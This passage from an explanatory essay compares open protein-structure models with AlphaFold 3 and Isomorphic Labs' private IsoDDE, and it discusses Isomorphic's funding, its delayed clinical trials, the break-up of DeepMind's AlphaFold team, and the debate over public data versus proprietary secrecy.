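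OpenFold3 has done less well at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. An antibody and its target usually have no long shared evolutionary history, so related sequences are little help in predicting how they fit together. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested several models on ARK-AB, a set of 164 recently published complexes. OpenFold3 predicted an acceptable fit in 21.9% of cases, while AlphaFold 3 scored 47.7% in a separate study using the same benchmark. The two studies' scores for other models differ by only a few points, so differences in method probably do not explain the gap. However, Hua and colleagues cite the 2025 preview of OpenFold3, and the March update may do better.

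The separate study, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026), comes from the Korean university KAIST. It also compares AlphaFold 3 with three newer open models: Protenix, from ByteDance; ESMFold2, which the research organisation Biohub (2026) released in May; and OpenDDE, which Hua and colleagues built at Aureka AI Research. The researchers generated 25 predictions for each case in the FoldBench benchmark and scored the one with the highest model confidence.

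| Model | Antibody and target | Protein and ligand | Protein and protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 52.4% | 61.2% | 74.1% |
| Protenix-v1 | 47.6% | 62.7% | 74.5% |
| ESMFold2 | 52.4% | 64.3% | 75.9% |
| OpenDDE | 59.4% | 55.3% | 74.1% |

By this measure, open models had caught up with AlphaFold 3 about two years after its publication, although none of them is best at everything. AlphaFold 3 keeps a small lead on the least familiar ligand structures in Runs N' Poses, scoring 28.9%, compared with 27.8% for ESMFold2 and 21.1% for Protenix.

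Catching up took a lot of computing power. Training OpenDDE used about 414,000 GPU-hours, which would take a university laboratory with eight GPUs almost six years. The signatories of the 2024 letter had warned that the need for so much computing would leave much of this research to companies, and two of the three open models in the table do come from companies.

Developers of open models can also make their later models proprietary. Scaling Biotech's *Open source protein models* reports that Boltz's developers set up a company in January 2026. Boltz-2 is still free, but Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026) reports that the company now charges for newer, proprietary models and that six of the world's twenty largest drug companies are paying customers.

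### What Isomorphic says IsoDDE can do

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic published a 27-page technical report on IsoDDE, its "drug design engine". Its main claim is that IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs of proteins and ligands. On the Runs N' Poses structures least like the training data, IsoDDE succeeded in 50% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 23.3%, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

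Whether IsoDDE "doubles" AlphaFold 3's performance depends on which AlphaFold 3 score is used. Jang and colleagues measured AlphaFold 3 at 28.9% on their low-similarity set, which would make IsoDDE's improvement about 1.7-fold, though the two groups may not have used exactly the same cases. The improvement is large either way, but IsoDDE still failed on half of these structures.

The report's other results cover three more tasks:

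- **Antibodies.** On 334 new complexes, IsoDDE made a highly accurate prediction 39% of the time, against 17% for AlphaFold 3 and 2% for Boltz-2. With far more computing, 1,000 runs for each complex, its score rose to 59%.
- **Binding affinity.** On a benchmark called FEP+ 4, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. A leading physical simulation scored 0.78, even though it starts from measured structures and IsoDDE does not. On another benchmark, OpenFE, the two were almost level, at 0.73 and 0.72.
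- **Binding pockets.** IsoDDE finds these using only the protein's sequence. On a scale from 0 to 1 it scored 0.75, and the open program P2Rank scored 0.51. For hidden pockets, which open only when a molecule binds, the scores were just 0.17 and 0.10.

The report discloses little about IsoDDE's design or training. It gives a cut-off date for the training data but does not describe the data's contents. Pandit and colleagues therefore left IsoDDE out of their comparison, since its advantage might simply come from more or better training examples. Outsiders cannot run IsoDDE either. The researcher amorehead pointed out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* that this prevents anyone from independently confirming the scores.

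AlQuraishi was nonetheless impressed, calling IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, *Scientific American*'s reprint of a *Nature* news story. He was particularly struck by its results for molecules very different from its training data, which suggested to him that Isomorphic had done something new. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," he said.

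Jaderberg, by then Isomorphic's president, said that the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the company had no plans to reveal the "secret sauce". He attributed the progress to computing power, data and algorithms, and hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams. The article does not quote him giving an explicit reason for the secrecy. The most likely reason is the one Kohli gave for AlphaFold 3, because Isomorphic uses IsoDDE in its own drug programmes and its work with pharmaceutical partners.

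Isomorphic announced IsoDDE on its own website. It avoided the main complaint in the 2024 letter because it did not ask a journal to endorse results that nobody could check. But scientists received less than they had in 2024, when they at least got pseudocode and a server. This gives some support to *Nature*'s argument for keeping companies involved in academic publishing, though it does not show that stricter rules would have made DeepMind withhold AlphaFold 3.

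### Does private data explain the gain?

Drug companies hold many protein structures that they have never put in the PDB. Diego del Alamo, a computational structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to partner with industry and may have gained access to such data. He said nobody outside could tell how much any such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and leads the company Boltz, doubted that private data was essential. His team was seeing gains that suggested "a lot of improvements" were still possible with public data.

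If del Alamo's suspicion is right, open developers may be unable to catch up even with better methods, because they lack the examples. If Corso is right, they mainly need better methods and more computing power, though Corso has a commercial interest in this being true. Isomorphic's statements don't establish which of them is right. Its director of machine learning, Michael Schaarschmidt, said the company uses public data, synthetic data and sources it will try to license. Jaderberg said the version in the report differs from those built for work with partners, which use other data. That makes it less likely that partners' data produced the published scores, but Isomorphic could still have used data it had licensed elsewhere.

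OpenDDE, released in July 2026, gives Corso some support, at least on antibodies. Hua and colleagues trained it on public structures and predictions, and report a 70.0% success rate on FoldBench's antibody cases, compared with the 75.6% that Isomorphic reports for IsoDDE. They describe OpenDDE's accuracy as "IsoDDE-level". That description is generous, since they acknowledge a remaining gap themselves, and Jang and colleagues measured only 59.4% for OpenDDE. Even so, OpenDDE has clearly passed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies without any known private data.

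No open model has come as close for drug molecules. Hua and colleagues do not claim that OpenDDE is optimised for ligands, and it does worse than AlphaFold 3 on them. IsoDDE reportedly scored 76.0% on FoldBench's protein-ligand cases. Jang and colleagues' best result was 67.7%, achieved by combining the internal representations of four models. One of these was AlphaFold 3, so a drug company could not use the combination commercially. Del Alamo's question therefore remains open for the task that matters most to Isomorphic.

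| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | IsoDDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | *Nature*, July 2021 | *Nature*, May 2024 | Company report, February 2026 |
| Code | Open since July 2021 | Non-commercial use since November 2024 | Private |
| Weights | Free to download | For academics, on request | Private |
| Permitted use | Any, including commercial | Non-commercial | Isomorphic's own projects and work with partners |

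## Who controls and profits from what followed AlphaFold, and is that a problem?

The most capable known descendant of AlphaFold belongs to Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis runs. Alphabet and a growing group of outside investors own the company, which has raised $7.7 billion since March 2025 but has not yet announced a human trial of any of its drugs. Google DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team. Critics object to companies having so much control over a field built with public money. This objection is weak for AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind gave away, but considerably stronger for the private system that followed.

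### How Isomorphic Labs makes money

Isomorphic's stated mission is to "solve all disease". In early 2022 it had just over a dozen people in a temporary London office, according to NBC Philadelphia, and it said little in public for years. Drug design fits Hassabis's idea of a good problem for AI because it involves searching an enormous space. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of 10^60 possible chemical compounds, only a tiny fraction of which could become medicines.

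Isomorphic Labs has two ways to earn money. It designs molecules for large drug companies, which pay a sum upfront and more if the research reaches agreed milestones. It also designs its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune disorders. *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company aims to license these drugs to other companies after early trials.

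Eli Lilly and Novartis signed the first partnerships with Isomorphic Labs in 2024. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Dubach, in an essay on AI-designed drugs, puts the possible milestone payments at $1.7 billion for Lilly and $1.2 billion for Novartis. The partners owe most of that only if the work succeeds, so the large totals are weak evidence that they expect it to. Novartis expanded its deal in February 2025, which is better evidence of confidence, and Johnson & Johnson signed one covering several targets in January 2026.

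MSD, known as Merck in the United States, joined Isomorphic's partners in November 2026. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Isomorphic will design small molecules against a single cancer target and that MSD will supply some of its private data. So partners do bring Isomorphic data that open developers cannot get, but this deal came too late to explain IsoDDE's February results.

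Most of the company's money so far has come from investors.

| Round | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital (lead) |
| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital (lead), Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital (leads), Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet and all the earlier investors |

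GV and CapitalG are Alphabet's investment arms. The upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis come to about 1% of the total raised. Isomorphic has not disclosed its valuation, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the company each investor owns. Quartz (2026) reports that Hassabis called a full separation from Alphabet "definitely one of the options".

### When will the first human trial begin?

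At Davos in January 2025, Hassabis said Isomorphic would "hopefully" have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). In July, Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, told Nolan that it was hiring for trials and getting "very close". No trial had started by the end of the year, and at Davos in January 2026 Hassabis gave a new date of the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

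In May he gave a different explanation for the missed date, telling Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had meant pre-clinical trials, the tests that come before any human takes a drug, which Isomorphic had by then begun. He did not name the drug or the disease. His explanation is hard to accept, because six months after Davos, Murdoch had described the same milestone as "starting to put these things into human beings", and nobody at the company seems to have corrected either man that year.

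Isomorphic had announced no human trial by early December 2026. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its $5 billion round on 17 November, it reported positive pre-clinical results and said it was moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". It gave no date, named no drug and published no data. Some rivals have already reached that stage. Insilico, another AI drug company, had drugs in trials in January, according to Fortune.

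A delay of a year or two counts against Isomorphic Labs' claim of speed, but delays are common in drug development and this does not mean that IsoDDE fails to work. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry, the company says the industry takes six years on average to identify a target and find a candidate drug, and that AI can cut this to months. Isomorphic Labs is five years old, but it spent much of that time building the design system, so its second and third drugs will be a fairer test than its first.

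A first trial would also show less than the publicity suggests, because it mainly measures how a drug behaves in the body and what dose people can tolerate. A molecule can fit its protein well and still not help patients, because the protein may matter less to the disease than researchers thought. Dubach finds it plausible but unproven that better models of structure will solve this problem too.

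### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the previous year, including enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics and projects built on Gemini, Google's large language model. Others joined Isomorphic. Nearly a quarter of the papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

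John Jumper was one of them. Earlier in the year he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, had joined an internal group trying to improve Google's coding models. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Adler and their colleague Alexander Pritzel were to follow.

Kohli told the Financial Times that for nine years DeepMind had organised its science around grand challenges, each with a concrete goal. "The strategy has evolved," he said. The lab now also builds Gemini-based systems meant to assist scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their work. DeepMind still works on specific scientific problems, such as fusion and genomics, so The Decoder goes too far in saying it has abandoned the old approach. But the researchers who had made that approach famous were no longer working together on proteins.

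Scientists outside the company took the news calmly. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, John Moult, who co-founded the CASP test, said that DeepMind had picked a problem where success or failure would be clear, and had succeeded. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed some of the ideas behind AlphaFold, said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" DeepMind said that many of the moves were more than a year old and that the database and prediction server remained available.

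"Done" applies to the problem CASP posed. Moult also listed problems that nobody has fully solved, including how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them. Binding is Isomorphic's business, so Alphabet is still working on that problem, but in a company that does not publish its methods.

Early in August Google announced that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over the laboratory. In his memo to staff, published in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis put AGI first, writing that it felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Isomorphic was another of his reasons. He wrote that he would be "leaning into my role at Isomorphic" because he had always believed that the most important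 use of AI should be to improve human health.

Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* describes a less flattering background of staff discontent, departures to rivals and a delayed Gemini model. Scientific American adds that his decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, though the magazine does not link that friction to his change of post. Still, if the report is right, the free release of AlphaFold 2 depended partly on a leader willing to defend it, and he no longer runs the laboratory.

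### Public data and private profit

S. Krishnaswamy makes the argument about public money in *A cautionary tale for open science*, a 2024 article in the Indian weekly *People's Democracy*. He points out that DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that scientists had measured and made freely available, then closed AlphaFold 3 to protect its return on investment. He fears that only rich institutions will be able to use such tools to find drugs, and that research on diseases of poorer countries will suffer most.

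The public contribution was large. Kohli says a single structure can cost more than $100,000. Even at an average of $100,000, the 170,000 structures in the PDB would have cost $17 billion, more than twice what Isomorphic has raised.

However, the archive loses nothing when a company learns from it, and scientists deposited their structures so that anyone could use them. Krishnaswamy himself accepts that companies have a valid interest in protecting their investments. One compromise he suggests is to release the code but restrict commercial use. DeepMind did roughly that with AlphaFold 3 five months later.

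The claim that DeepMind repaid the public is convincing for AlphaFold 2. Fortune (2025) reports that more than 40,000 academic papers cite the original work directly and that more than 400 successful patent applications mention it. These figures come partly from DeepMind, and a citation may mean very little, but Hill and Stein's evidence that research on newly predicted proteins grew also supports the claim. Nobody can put a reliable price on what the public gave or what it received, but it did receive something in return, and the predictions remain free even for companies and countries that paid nothing towards them.

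The public has received much less from IsoDDE. Isomorphic trained it partly on public data but has so far released only a report of its scores. Any medicines it leads to would be far more valuable, though patients and health services would have to buy them. Some of the profit could go to governments, since the UK Sovereign AI Fund and Temasek, which Singapore's government owns, are investors, but their stakes don't give scientists access to the model.

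The company now wants more public data. In evidence to Parliament, it says that British data, including UK Biobank's health records and genetic data, have helped its development. It asks the government to make National Health Service data easier to use and to link them with genetic and cellular data. It also calls for openness with patients about how companies use such data, but it does not offer access to IsoDDE in return. The scientists who filled the PDB attached no conditions to it, but the government is still building its data service and can set some, such as a share of revenue or free use of the resulting models by public researchers.

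### Research that a company can drop

After the Nobel announcements of October 2024, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University called for more public investment in research. He told Reuters that much of Big Tech was interested in "making money by pushing chatbots", with only pockets of innovation (Coulter, *Google's Nobel prize winners stir debate over AI research*). His worry fits well with what happened in 2026, when Google moved a Nobel laureate from protein science to coding models because it was behind its competitors in coding. He then left for one of those competitors.

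Moult doubts that the break-up will do serious harm, "because other people are now doing it, too". He is probably right, but they can do it because of what DeepMind already released. AlphaFold 2 no longer depends on the company. AlphaFold 3 was more vulnerable at first, when outsiders could use it only through a website that DeepMind could have closed.

IsoDDE poses a different risk. Outside researchers have never been able to use it, so few can depend on it, and if Isomorphic dropped it, the immediate harm would fall mostly on the company's partners. But IsoDDE's methods could also be lost, and other scientists would then have to rediscover them.

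### Methods that nobody can check

Besides objecting that outsiders cannot verify IsoDDE's scores, amorehead worries that its example may make companies feel freer to delay or refuse the release of new models, which would damage a field that relies on independent checks.

A defender of Isomorphic can answer that regulators will require evidence from trials, whatever software the chemists used to design a drug. This is a good answer about the safety of medicines, but it does not help a scientist who wants to know whether IsoDDE predicts unfamiliar molecules better than other models, or why.

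The answer may also weaken. In its evidence to Parliament, Isomorphic asks for a national commission to advise on how regulators should treat "computationally generated evidence", including predicted structures, binding affinities and toxicity. If predictions start to replace some laboratory tests, regulators will need to know how far they can trust the model that made them. They could examine the model confidentially, so this is a stronger argument for outside testing than for publication. The problem does not arise with AlphaFold 2 or, for academics, with AlphaFold 3.

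### Prizes, talent and computing power

The Nobel committees honoured people with Google connections twice in one week in 2024. The day before the chemistry prize was announced, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, shared the physics prize with John Hopfield for early work on machine learning. Coulter's report describes two complaints that followed.

One criticism was about the prize categories. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, thought the science deserved a Nobel but called the categories of both the physics and chemistry prizes "dubious". She said the lack of a Nobel for computer science had distorted the result. Giansiracusa asked whether Hinton's work was physics at all. That objection is weaker for the chemistry prize, since the structure of proteins is a long-standing problem in chemistry.

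The other complaint was about money. Coulter writes that profits from Google's dominant position have let it and other large companies outpace universities in groundbreaking AI research, and that some people saw the prizes as a sign of how hard it had become for academics to compete. In *Cautious Optimism*, Metz, Lohr and McCabe (2024) likewise trace Google's large research projects to the tens of billions of dollars it earns each year from search.

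The prizes are mixed evidence for this. David Baker, who received half of the chemistry prize, works at a university, and Hinton's physics prize was for work he did decades before joining Google. The movement of researchers is stronger evidence, since The Decoder's account of the AlphaFold researchers lists Google, Isomorphic and Anthropic as destinations, but no university. The cost of training models such as OpenDDE also pushes research towards companies.

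Defenders reply that DeepMind paid for something universities had failed to achieve, which is true of AlphaFold 2. Progress at CASP had stalled for years before DeepMind entered, and The Next Web (2021) argues that the company would have gone bankrupt before succeeding without Alphabet's money. In the same article, Liam McGuffin, who develops protein-prediction software at the University of Reading, says the success also relied on decades of earlier research and public data.

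Baker's group then came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy within about seven months of seeing DeepMind's presentation. Universities could evidently build such a system once they knew it was possible and roughly how it worked. DeepMind deserves credit for going first and taking the risk, but its success does not show that only a company could have done it. Nobody can make the same comparison for IsoDDE, because its methods are secret.

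### Do medicines need private models?

Hassabis defends Isomorphic by pointing to its purpose. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the May round, he said the money would help it build the design engine "at scale" to solve all disease. In his August memo he wrote that AI now had to prove its value to the world and that helping to cure diseases such as cancer was the best way to do it. He doesn't explain in either statement why the engine has to be private. The closest thing to an explanation is still Kohli's 2024 statement that openness had to leave room for Isomorphic's commercial work.

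The usual argument for patents is that investors will not fund a drug's development if a competitor can copy the result. Development takes years and a great deal of money, and Nolan says the chance of success is sometimes just 10% once trials begin. Isomorphic plans to spend part of its latest $5 billion on preparing for and running trials, which would be hard to fund with university grants.

This is a good argument for patents on drugs but a weaker one for secrecy about software, because a company can patent a molecule no matter who else has the program that helped design it. Drug companies have used AlphaFold 2 on equal terms since 2022, and the patent applications that mention it suggest that a free tool does not stop people from owning what they make with it. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that some large drug companies even support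 open alternatives. They have an obvious reason to, since otherwise they might depend on a supplier that also develops its own drugs.

An established drug company has laboratories, trial staff and products to sell, whereas Isomorphic's main asset is a model that nobody else has. If it published IsoDDE, Lilly or Novartis could run the system and would have less reason to pay for Isomorphic's help. Investors might have put in much less than $7.7 billion if they had expected it to publish. The company may well need secrecy, but that doesn't show that secrecy is needed to develop new medicines. To show that patients gain from it, Isomorphic would need to produce drugs that open models could not have helped others find, and none of its drugs has yet reached a human trial.
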